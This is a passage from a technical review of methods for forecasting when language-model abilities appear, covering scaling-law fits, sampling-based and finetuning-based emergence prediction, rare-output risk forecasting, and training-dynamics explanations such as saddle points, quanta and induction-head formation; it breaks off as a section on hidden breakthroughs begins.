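The three dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation between models. The first accounted for nearly 80% and was roughly an average of all eight tests. The other two gave extra weight to reasoning and programming. Within each model family, a model's score on the first dimension rose in an almost straight line with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed between families. Ten times the compute added 0.52 to the score for Llama-2 models and 0.13 for the older OPT models.

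Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on the stronger models, in points on a rescaled 0–100 score.

| Task | Curve based on compute | Curve based on ability dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Answering questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
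| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

The standard split fitted the curves to 47 models and held out 30 with more compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, so many of the fitted models had nearly perfect scores that the forecast was trivial. The researchers therefore lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removed GSM8K from the standard benchmarks. They report that they could often locate the transition from models that scored only slightly above chance. Having dozens of models helped, because they filled in the steep part of the curve. The researchers also published their curves in May 2024 and found that September that the predictions held up well on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

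This is the best record of the three methods on tasks known for jumps, but step 4 requires the stronger model's own scores on the standard benchmarks, so that model must already exist. The method predicts a model's score on one test from its scores on others, which is useful when the test is expensive. On AgentBench, a set of tasks that require many successive actions, the method was fitted to weaker models and predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 with a typical error of 1.5 points. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, a developer would first have to estimate its position on the ability dimensions from its planned compute. That estimate would add an error that the table does not include, and Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not carry over directly to pretraining.

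### How often do scores follow a predictable trend?

The successes above come from tasks that researchers chose. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at a broader set, the 46 tasks in an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. They called a task predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 (39%) met that standard. On the other 28, scores changed direction, scattered too widely, showed no trend, fell as loss improved, or stayed flat and then rose steeply.

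The 39% figure does not measure how often forecasts of jumps succeed, because only the flat-then-steep tasks involve a jump, and a forecaster with a few models on the steep part could fit an S-curve to those tasks. The finding is more useful as a warning against assuming that a task has a smooth trend just because loss does.

The trend can also depend on how researchers run the study. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate projects. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores followed a clean trend in one project but changed direction in the other, which used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, one project showed no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The trend was visible in the other project, whose models covered a wider range.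 Some of the "trendless" tasks in such studies may therefore be predictable.

Even the choice of text for measuring loss matters. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed to improve sooner than those trained on C4 when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the order reversed. A forecaster comparing two training mixtures could therefore pick either one, depending on which text they used to measure loss, and there is no agreed way to choose that text.

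### Tuning, and how far a curve extends

Some of the irregularity in small-scale studies comes from poor tuning. In October 2026, Lourie and colleagues showed that the scaling law for very small models appears only after a thorough search for good training settings. With 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they could not estimate the law reliably, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. Good settings are rarer in smaller models. Of the random combinations they tried, 7.9% came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a laboratory tunes its small models too little, their losses will be too high by varying amounts, and the curve fitted to them will have the wrong shape.

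Better tuning has not removed the limit on how far scaling laws can be extrapolated. The laws from that study extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, laws fitted to independent samples of runs gave increasingly different predictions, because they had different estimates of ε, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Small models' losses are so far above ε that they provide little information about its value.

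If an ability begins at a particular loss, curves that nearly match on small training runs can give very different predictions of when it will appear. Consider two hypothetical scaling laws for loss, 1.5 + 2.0/c^0.10 and 1.8 + 1.7/c^0.12, where c is compute as a multiple of the smallest run. Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, their predicted losses never differ by more than 0.02. But an ability that begins at a loss of 2.2 would appear at about 36,000 times the smallest run's compute under the first law and about 170,000 times under the second. A forecaster with excellent data from the small runs could therefore still be wrong by a factor of almost five about the compute needed.

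How far a curve can extend varies between studies. Marin's accurate loss forecast covered a factor of 300, though even the smallest Delphi model had 447 million parameters, far more than the models in the tuning study. For test scores, *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how often a model would solve a problem were useful only when the largest fitted model's compute was within about two orders of magnitude of the target's. With 10,000 attempts per problem, the limit shrank to about one and a half orders of magnitude.

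### When the relation between compute and scores changes

A curve that was accurate last year can be wrong for this year's models, because training methods improve. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026. They wanted to know how high a score developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after all later training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-curve to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each level of compute. They divided part of the collection into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked each period's curve against the next period's models.

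On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the old curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The clearest exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, where new models kept scoring above the old curve. In a second analysis, based on model size and date, the estimated top score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on MATH Level 5, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Some of this may reflect longer training, since two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. But a forecast based on an early size curve for mathematics would have missed almost the entire rise.

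The stability of the other four benchmarks is less impressive than it sounds. If 96% of new models fall below the curve instead of the intended 98%, the error is only two points, even though twice as many models exceed the curve as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the S-curve had an average error of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Zhang and colleagues also restricted these comparisons to levels of compute that both periods covered, so they tested whether a curve remains valid over time, not whether it extends to larger models.

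### The case for curve fitting

Krajewski and colleagues argue that forecasts of downstream test scores are more reliable than critics have made them look. In 130 experiments with one modern training recipe, scores on popular tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code closely followed the team's simple formula. This is strong evidence against the view that test scores are inherently unpredictable. A laboratory controls its own recipe, so it can avoid many of the inconsistencies that Lourie and colleagues found between projects.

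But their own results depend heavily on that control. When they trained a second series of models on C4 alone, the formula still fitted eight tasks well, but scores on code and mathematics fell to chance, and mathematics no longer showed the clear trend it had shown with the same compute in the first series. They also say that extrapolation becomes reliable only above an amount of compute that differs from task to task, and that fits below it can be brittle. The two sides therefore largely agree that a curve fitted before the rise begins is not a dependable forecast, which is the case that matters most for predicting jumps.

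Average performance over many tasks is more predictable than performance on single tasks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, over five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance on BIG-Bench and MMLU followed a fairly smooth S-curve. An average can rise smoothly even if performance on every task jumps. If 50 tasks each went from 0% to 100% at a single point, and those points were spread evenly over five orders of magnitude of compute, the average would rise steadily by 20 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster could extend that trend with confidence without knowing which ten tasks would jump next.

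According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by extrapolating from models trained with as little as a thousandth of the compute. The average followed a smooth trend, but on some individual problems larger models did worse than smaller ones. Predicting one dangerous ability is like predicting performance on a single problem, so an accurate forecast of the average may be little help to a safety team.

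## Can outputs reveal an ability before ordinary tests do?

Outputs can sometimes reveal an ability before ordinary tests do. An ordinary test takes one answer per question, so a model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts usually scores zero, like a model that never succeeds. Researchers have tried to tell such models apart by drawing far more answers, briefly training the model on the task, sorting the questions, and looking at other tests. In the best result so far, they located the point where scores begin to rise using models with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On other tasks, the same method gave only half as much warning.

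### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, introduced a procedure called PassUntil for tasks on which a program can check each answer:

1. Draw an answer at random, using the model's own probabilities.
2. Check it immediately.
3. Repeat until r answers have passed, where r is usually 1 or 2.
4. Divide r by K, the number of answers drawn. The result, r/K, is the estimated success rate.

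If the first correct answer comes on the 8,000th draw, the estimate is 1 in 8,000. Easy questions need only a few draws, so hard ones use most of the computing. The researchers gave up on a question after 10,000 draws on HumanEval, the set of programming problems, and after 100,000 on their other tasks.

Rarer abilities take more draws to measure. Measuring a success rate of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000 draws on average with r = 1, and twice as many with r = 2. At 10,000 draws per problem, a model that could solve none of HumanEval's 164 problems would use 1.64 million draws. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, call this overhead prohibitive. Early lucky successes also inflate the estimates. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, the estimate r/K is about nine times too high on average with r = 1, and about twice too high with r = 2. Waiting for more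 successes reduces the error but takes proportionally more draws.

Estimating how success rates are spread across a set of questions takes less compute. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, assume that the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They choose the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures, and use most of the attempts on the hardest questions. With an average of 1 to 100 attempts per question, they predicted how many questions a model would solve if given up to about 1,000 attempts at each, more accurately than earlier methods. The prediction depends on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, where a small number of attempts provides the least data.

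A model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts. Anyone who can check answers automatically may therefore be able to use an ability that an ordinary test scores as zero.

### What PassUntil predicted

Hu and colleagues expected the success rate PU of a model with N parameters to follow this formula, where c and α are fitted constants:

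PU = e^(−c/N^α)

The PassUntil formula has the same shape as the one Krajewski and colleagues later fitted to test scores, but it uses parameter count where theirs uses compute. Unlike those scores, PassUntil values can be non-zero for models that would otherwise all score zero.

To test it, Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different mixtures of code and text. They fitted the curves to six models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and forecast the success rate of a model with 2.4 billion. Their most detailed method fitted a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never solved, it used the loss on the correct answer to help estimate the success rate.

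| Task | Actual success rate | Forecast | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.279% | 4.402% | 2.9% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.352% | 1.7% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.311% | 19% |

The paper's headline error of 0.05% is the lowest of the four. A simpler curve, fitted to the average over all questions, missed the same target by 9%. The target model was also close in scale to the models used in the fit, with 1.6 times the parameters and about 2.5 times the compute of the largest. It had not yet made a jump, and still failed 94% of its attempts at HumanEval. The experiment shows that an ability can grow along a measurable curve while success is still rare, but not that the curve stays accurate once success becomes common.

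Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when the real success rate is tiny. In the Emoji Movie task, models name a film described in emojis. The researchers removed nine of its 50 questions because the titles were common words, such as "it", that models of any size might produce by chance. PassUntil does not work on multiple-choice tests, where guessing hides any slight ability.

Some abilities also grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which the model must pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples, such as rewriting a date in a strange format. On five, growth sped up with model size, so a curve fitted to the smallest models would have underestimated the larger ones. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models produced no correct answer in 100,000 draws on some questions or on the whole task, which left too few points to judge. The researchers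 later fitted a different curve to the accelerating tasks but did not predict any of them in advance.

They suggest that a model may contain two mechanisms for the same task, one of which improves faster with size. The following figures are invented, but they follow the PassUntil formula:

| Model size, relative to the smallest | Success rate of mechanism A | Success rate of mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
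| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0000000001% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 42% |

Sampling the two smallest models would measure almost nothing but mechanism A. The resulting forecast for the largest model would be about 3%, when that model would score at least 42%. More samples would not help much, because a correct answer doesn't show which mechanism produced it. Hu and colleagues conclude that forecasting such cases requires a better understanding of how the models work inside, though they describe their test of this idea as superficial.

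### Training small models on the task

Finetuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, usually of one task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that finetuning makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that with more examples it appears in even weaker ones. They used this pattern to estimate how capable a model must be to show the ability without finetuning.

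They describe a test score with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score from guessing, and A is the steepness of the rise. E is the loss at which the rise begins. Their "emergence law" then describes how E depends on D, the number of finetuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

Here k, α and C are constants. With fewer examples, E falls, so a model must reach a lower loss before its score starts to rise. The method has four steps:

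1. Take several checkpoints of a small model that cannot yet do the task.
2. Finetune a copy of each one on random subsets of the task's training data, from the full set down to a few hundred examples.
3. Fit all the constants to the resulting scores together.
4. Reduce D almost to nothing and read off E. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researchers set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary test prompt.

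Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model in OpenLLaMA, an open model series. They then used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where the rise actually began. Their four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical. To measure how early they could make a forecast, they removed the latest checkpoints one at a time and counted a forecast as successful if it stayed within 0.1 of the true loss.

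| Benchmark | Error in loss, using all the 3-billion checkpoints | Compute at the start of the rise, relative to the earliest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.041 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

These forecasts come from models at or near chance level, so they are more relevant to sudden jumps than most of the successful curve fits. They also depend heavily on the last few checkpoints. Removing the last checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985. On MMLU, the error was 0.076 without the last two checkpoints and 0.664 without the last three. The true thresholds on all four tests lay between 1.81 and 1.99, so an error of 0.664 or 0.985 makes a forecast useless.

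Even the 0.1 allowance is generous. Snell and colleagues read Meta's published loss chart as showing a difference of exactly 0.1 in loss between the LLaMA 2 models with 13 and 34 billion parameters, although the larger one took 2.6 times the compute. A forecast could therefore count as a success even if its compute estimate was off by a factor almost as large as the warning. Most of the errors in the table are well inside the allowance, but the longest warning on MMLU had an error of 0.076.

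The method also relies on models with equal loss having equal abilities. This held for the OpenLLaMA models, with and without finetuning. But Xu and colleagues found that, at the same loss, smaller models could beat larger ones on C-Eval, the Chinese exam, and a different learning-rate schedule changed GSM8K scores. An emergence law fitted to one training recipe may therefore not apply to another.

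Snell and colleagues also tried a harder set of programming problems, called APPS. LLaMA 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters solved less than 0.2% of them. After finetuning all three models, the researchers estimated that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Another way of calculating the uncertainty gave a wider range of 225 to 830 billion. There is no LLaMA 2 model of that size to check the forecast against.

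Snell and colleagues measured only test scores, but their method requires access to the model's weights because it relies on finetuning. On MMLU, changing the number of examples in the prompt did not move the threshold at which the ability appears. Neither did prefix tuning, which trains extra inputs placed before the prompt without changing the model's weights. Even a very restricted form of finetuning moved the threshold about as far as full finetuning did. Someone who can only send questions to a model therefore cannot use the method. Getting enough data points also takes the least compute when checkpoints have been saved. Nobody yet knows whether finetuning speeds up the formation of an ability or brings out one that is already there.

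### Sorting questions by difficulty

A flat average score can hide opposite trends on easy and hard questions. If a model's score on easy questions goes from 30% to 40% to 35% as the model grows, while its score on hard ones goes from 20% to 10% to 15%, the average stays at 25%. The average starts to climb once both scores improve.

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied 56 public models on six multiple-choice tests. They ranked the questions by difficulty, based on how much probability the weaker models gave to the correct option. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then recovered, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped, and then rose again at about the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply.

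One MMLU question shows why a larger model might do worse for a while. The question is about where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, small models gave a probability of 29% to an option that would be right without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct one. A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse on this question than one that guesses.

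Wu and Lo turned the pattern into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They split the questions into three groups, fitted one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group, and averaged the two. They then converted the result into accuracy using the relationship found in weaker models. On MMLU, the method predicted the rise, but an ordinary S-curve fitted to the same models missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve also gave a reasonable forecast, though it did not capture the acceleration.

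This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks. Wu and Lo identified the threshold by eye from the full chart, then made the forecast using only the models below it. A real forecaster would not know where the threshold was. They also chose a quadratic curve for the hard questions because they expected a U shape, and a quadratic that has begun to turn upwards must keep rising. Sorting the questions could also exaggerate the pattern. If larger models become more confident whether they are right or wrong, grouping questions by those models' average scores will push the groups apart even if the models have learned nothing.

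Xu and colleagues at ByteDance drew 100 answers per question from each of several small models, then grouped questions whose success rates grew in similar ways. They predicted a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on eight benchmarks with an average error of 1.55 percentage points. They extrapolated only the groups that were already improving, left out questions on which the small models showed no growth, and estimated the full score from its usual relationship to the score on the predictable questions. This works for a benchmark average, but it gives no separate warning about the questions that no small model can answer.

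### Using other tasks as a proxy

Zhang, Yan and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (2026), use scores on tasks that a model can already do to predict one that it cannot. Tool use here means calling outside programs to complete a task. Starting from 42 candidate benchmarks, they weighted tasks by two properties:

- Alignment is the correlation between scores on the task and scores on T-Eval, a test of tool use, across 34 public models.
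- Consistency is the variation in scores between small models trained on different data, divided by the variation between models whose training differed only by chance. On C3, a Chinese reading test, the ratio was 57. On OCNLI, a Chinese test of logical inference, it was 0.88, so chance mattered more than the data.

The researchers then compared six training set-ups, combining three ways of filtering the data with two learning-rate schedules. They calculated a weighted proxy score for each set-up at four points in pretraining and used it to predict which would be best at tool use after finetuning. Six set-ups make 15 pairs, so random guessing would put about seven or eight pairs in the wrong order.

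For models with 7 billion parameters, the proxy score put the three data filters in the correct order after 0.5 trillion of 3.6 trillion tokens. The three pairs it could not separate differed only in their learning-rate schedules, which had not yet diverged. By the end of pretraining, it had one pair in the wrong order on each of two tool-use tests, while validation loss had eight wrong on one test and nine on the other. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, the early ranking was less accurate, with five pairs wrong at 0.5 trillion tokens, falling to between zero and two by the end.

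This method is useful for choosing between recipes, but it does not predict whether or when tool use will appear. All six of the larger models scored between 56% and 60% on T-Eval after finetuning, so the method was ranking models that could all do the task by then. The alignment weights also came from public models that already had tool-use scores. For an ability that no model has yet shown, there would be no scores to correlate with.

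### Rare behaviour after release

An ability can seem to appear suddenly even when the model does not change, because many more people try the model after release. If one query in 100,000 reliably produces a dangerous answer, a test with 10,000 queries has about a 10% chance of including such a query, while a deployment with a million queries is almost certain to include one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this risk from the probability that each test query will produce the behaviour, even if it did not do so during the test. The method extends the trend in the ten highest probabilities to larger numbers of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, suggests that the negative logarithm of the highest probability should shrink by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For instance, if the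 highest probability is one in a million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries, its negative base-10 logarithm falls from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The highest probability among 100,000 queries would then be about 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. For most of these tests they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers and predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. 75% of these predictions were correct. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output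 Distributions* (2026) combines the same kind of extrapolation with estimates for each query that take less compute.

These forecasts are about deployment, not training. They assume a fixed model and the same mix of queries before and after release, but Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model's answers. The results also cannot show whether the next model or checkpoint will be more capable.

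### Someone has to choose the test

All five approaches can find an ability only once someone has named it and built a way to measure it. PassUntil needs a program that recognises a correct answer, and an emergence law also needs examples to train on. Sorting by difficulty needs a set of marked questions. The proxy method needs scores from models that already have the ability, and a forecast of rare outputs needs a rule for recognising the behaviour.

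This is manageable for risks that developers already track, such as models helping people make weapons. It is harder for long tasks that combine many skills, where Snell and colleagues expect finetuning on a limited set of examples to work less well.

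## Why does training produce abrupt changes under a smooth loss curve?

Many abilities can appear abruptly because they depend on several parts of a network that have to develop together, and the outputs barely improve until all of those parts have developed. The loss curve stays smooth because it averages over a huge number of predictions, which improve at different times. Researchers can predict some of these changes, but not all, from measurements inside the network.

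### Plateaus and saddle points

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how a jump develops in a very simple network that has two layers of weights and can only multiply and add. The network learns separate patterns linking inputs to outputs, each with a strength s. In data about living things, for example, a strong pattern might distinguish animals from plants, and a weaker one birds from fish.

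For a single pattern, let a be the weight from the input to the middle of the network, and b the weight from the middle to the output. The network's response is ab, and the squared error is (s − ab)². Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error:

τ da/dt = b(s − ab)

τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here t is training time, and τ is a constant that is larger when the learning rate is lower. Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so if both start near zero, both grow slowly. If they are equal, the two equations combine into one for their product, u = ab:

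τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The time that u takes to grow from a starting value u₀ is then:

t = (τ/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀)/(u₀(s − u))]

With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the formula gives these values:

| Training time | Learned strength u | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| 1.16τ | 0.01 | 0.980 |
| 2.35τ | 0.1 | 0.810 |
| 3.45τ | 0.5 | 0.250 |
| 4.55τ | 0.9 | 0.010 |

By 1.16τ, u has grown tenfold, but the squared error has fallen by less than 2%. Most of the improvement comes between 2.35τ and 4.55τ. A researcher who could measure u would see it grow almost exponentially, at a rate close to 2s/τ. The learning rate fixes τ, so two early measurements would be enough to estimate s and the time of the jump. A forecast made at 1.16τ would come 2.3τ before the halfway point.

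The initial plateau surrounds a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the slope of the error is zero although lower errors lie nearby. The plateau exists because the two weights, a and b, have to grow together. If a were fixed at 1, b would follow τ db/dt = s − b, and the error would fall by about 90% in the first 1.16τ.

Smaller starting weights make the plateau longer but don't make the jump more gradual. With u₀ = 0.000001, u reaches one half at 6.9τ instead of 3.45τ, but still takes 2.2τ to rise from 0.1 to 0.9. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) proves a general version of this for networks that learn many patterns. The network stays near one saddle point while the next pattern grows with little effect on the loss, then moves quickly to the next saddle point and repeats the process. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Stronger patterns are learned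 first, because the learning time is roughly proportional to 1/s. Patterns with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, each starting at 0.001, would reach half strength at about 1.0τ, 1.9τ and 3.5τ.

It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Saxe and colleagues saw similar curves in a small nonlinear network, but thought the similarity probably depended on the task. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) considers the saddle-to-saddle picture most applicable to early training and simple settings, because in larger networks it becomes mixed up with noise and changes across many weights. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has fully established the connection in realistic transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that noise helps training leave saddle points, although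 a run can still spend most of its time near them. If noise ends the plateau, the early growth of u may be a poor guide to when the jump will come.

Researchers also need to know which u to measure. In the linear network, they can calculate the patterns from the data before training starts, but nobody can do this for an ability such as writing software.

### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

With three patterns, the total error falls in visible steps. With thousands, the steps can merge into a smooth curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used this idea to explain how scaling laws and sudden abilities can exist together. They make three assumptions:

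1. A network's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which it has either learned or not learned. A quantum might be a fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list.
2. Networks learn the most useful quanta first.
3. The frequency with which predictions need each quantum follows a power law. The quantum ranked k is useful in a fraction of cases proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

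A network that has learned the first n quanta still makes errors on predictions that require a later one. Adding up the frequencies of those later quanta gives a remaining loss roughly proportional to 1/n^α, which is a scaling law. If learning time is also inversely proportional to frequency, the kth quantum takes k^(α+1) times as long to learn as the first.

In a simple case, α = 1 and every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. Then 61% of predictions need the first quantum, 0.6% need the tenth and 0.006% need the hundredth.

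| Training time, relative to learning the first quantum | Quanta learned | Removable loss that remains | Share of the remainder that the next quantum removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39% | 39% |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.6% | 1% |

Learning the 101st quantum improves the predictions that depend on it just as abruptly as learning the second does. But it removes only 1% of the remaining loss, so the drop would be hard to see on the overall curve.

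Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial problem made of 500 tasks. In each task, a small network had to classify the number of 1s at three particular positions in a 100-bit string as odd or even. Some tasks came up much more often than others. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped steeply, at a different time for each task, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The results on real text were less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it improved over several sizes. This could mean that most predictions rely on several quanta, or that learning is gradual and there are no quanta. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. They also had only one run per model size, so chance could have caused some of the sharp drops.

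They also tried to find quanta directly. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model's loss on each token depended on the model's weights. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill, such as increasing a number in a sequence. The model's scaling law implied that group size should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but only weakly supports it.

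The quantization model suggests forecasting when an ability will appear by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If one skill appears after 10 billion tokens, an equally difficult skill that is useful a fifth as often should appear after about 50 billion. But the model predicts no earlier signs inside the network, because it assumes that each skill, or quantum, is absent until the moment the network learns it. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the model and suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, a network should contain partly learned skills that a forecaster could measure.

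### Abilities that need several parts

Some abilities combine simpler ones, and appear only when the model has learned the last of these. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues showed this in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), using image generators trained on simple shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small. The training images covered only some of the eight combinations, and each image differed from a small blue triangle in at least two attributes.

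By the fourth pass through the data, the generated images had roughly the right shapes and sizes, but the shapes were mostly red until about the tenth pass. Around the twentieth, the model could draw blue shapes in combinations that differed from the training images in one attribute. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around the fortieth. The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct, so one wrong attribute kept the score low. When they added the probabilities instead, progress looked smooth.

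They illustrate the effect with a formula. If an ability needs n parts, and the model has a chance p of learning each missing part at every step, then the chance that it has all of them after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

For p = 1%, this gives:

| Steps | Chance of having one particular part | Chance of having all ten parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 200 | 87% | 24% |
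| 300 | 95% | 60% |
| 400 | 98% | 83% |

More complicated abilities do not take much longer to learn. An ability with ten parts has an even chance of being complete after about 270 steps, and one with 100 parts after about 495. Many complex abilities could therefore appear close together once a model has learned most of the basic ones. The formula assumes that a model learns each part independently and never forgets it, and this is unlikely to hold exactly in a real network. Okawa and colleagues found a similar order of learning when they trained a generator on photographs of faces, except that the model learned one unseen combination of gender, smile and hair colour before it had learned the combinations in the training data. They attribute this to a gender imbalance in the photographs.

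Forecasters can predict this kind of jump without looking inside the network. In the shapes experiment, they could see from the images that colour was the missing part. A forecaster who knows the parts of a dangerous ability can test each one and track the one that is improving most slowly. Internal measurements become more useful when a part has no visible effect until the others are present.

### Smooth parts and a sharp whole

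The parts of an induction head are like this. An attention head is a component that collects information from selected earlier positions in the text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how these heads form in a small transformer with two layers of attention. The model saw two images, each followed by a label, then a third image of the same kind as one of the first two, and had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one example to the next, so memorising them didn't help.

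At first the model learned only to pick one of the two labels in its context, and its accuracy stayed at about 50%. Its accuracy then rose rapidly to 99.99%. Several attention heads in the second layer had learned the task, and their contributions added together. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy alone, as did the other heads together when it was removed.

Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one active head in the second layer. Whichever head they chose, the network still went through a plateau and a jump, only somewhat later. Extra heads therefore speed up learning, but the jump must come from something that happens within a single circuit. The survey by Barez and colleagues instead attributes the jump to the combined effect of many heads that develop gradually.

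To find the cause, the researchers used a method called clamping. They gave the network the finished result of one step in the circuit from the beginning of training, and watched it learn the rest. They identified three parts that have to work together:

- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The second layer matches the current image to the earlier one.
- The second layer copies the matching label to the output.

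The network's loss fell smoothly from the start when it had to learn only to copy the label, and largely did so when it had to learn only the matching. When the researchers supplied just the first part, the network still went through a plateau and then a jump, which was sharper than in the full network. They conclude that the jump probably comes from the interaction of three parts that are each learned smoothly. Their simple mathematical model is a version of Saxe and colleagues' equation that multiplies three quantities instead of two.

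The third quantity matters for forecasting. If all three are equal and their product is u, the equation becomes τ du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). With s = 1 and u starting at 0.001, u reaches 0.01 at 5.4τ and one half at 9.1τ. Unlike in the two-layer case, its proportional growth rate rises early on. A forecaster who assumed that u would keep growing at its average exponential rate up to 5.4τ would expect it to reach one half at about 14.5τ. The forecaster would have warning of the jump from the internal measurement, but would predict it much too late.

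The parts also explain why some data delayed the jump. More kinds of image made matching slower to learn, and more labels made copying slower to learn. The network learned each part in isolation much faster than it learned the full circuit, so Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could test how new data affects each part without waiting for the whole jump. But researchers must already understand the finished circuit to do this. Singh and colleagues don't see how existing internal measurements would have revealed the three parts, and they studied only a two-layer network on an artificial task.

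### Searching a training run for hidden jumps

A researcher who doesn't know which ability to look for can try to split the loss curve into its components. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA, which splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in the weights. A direction here is a particular way of changing many weights at once. The method has four steps:

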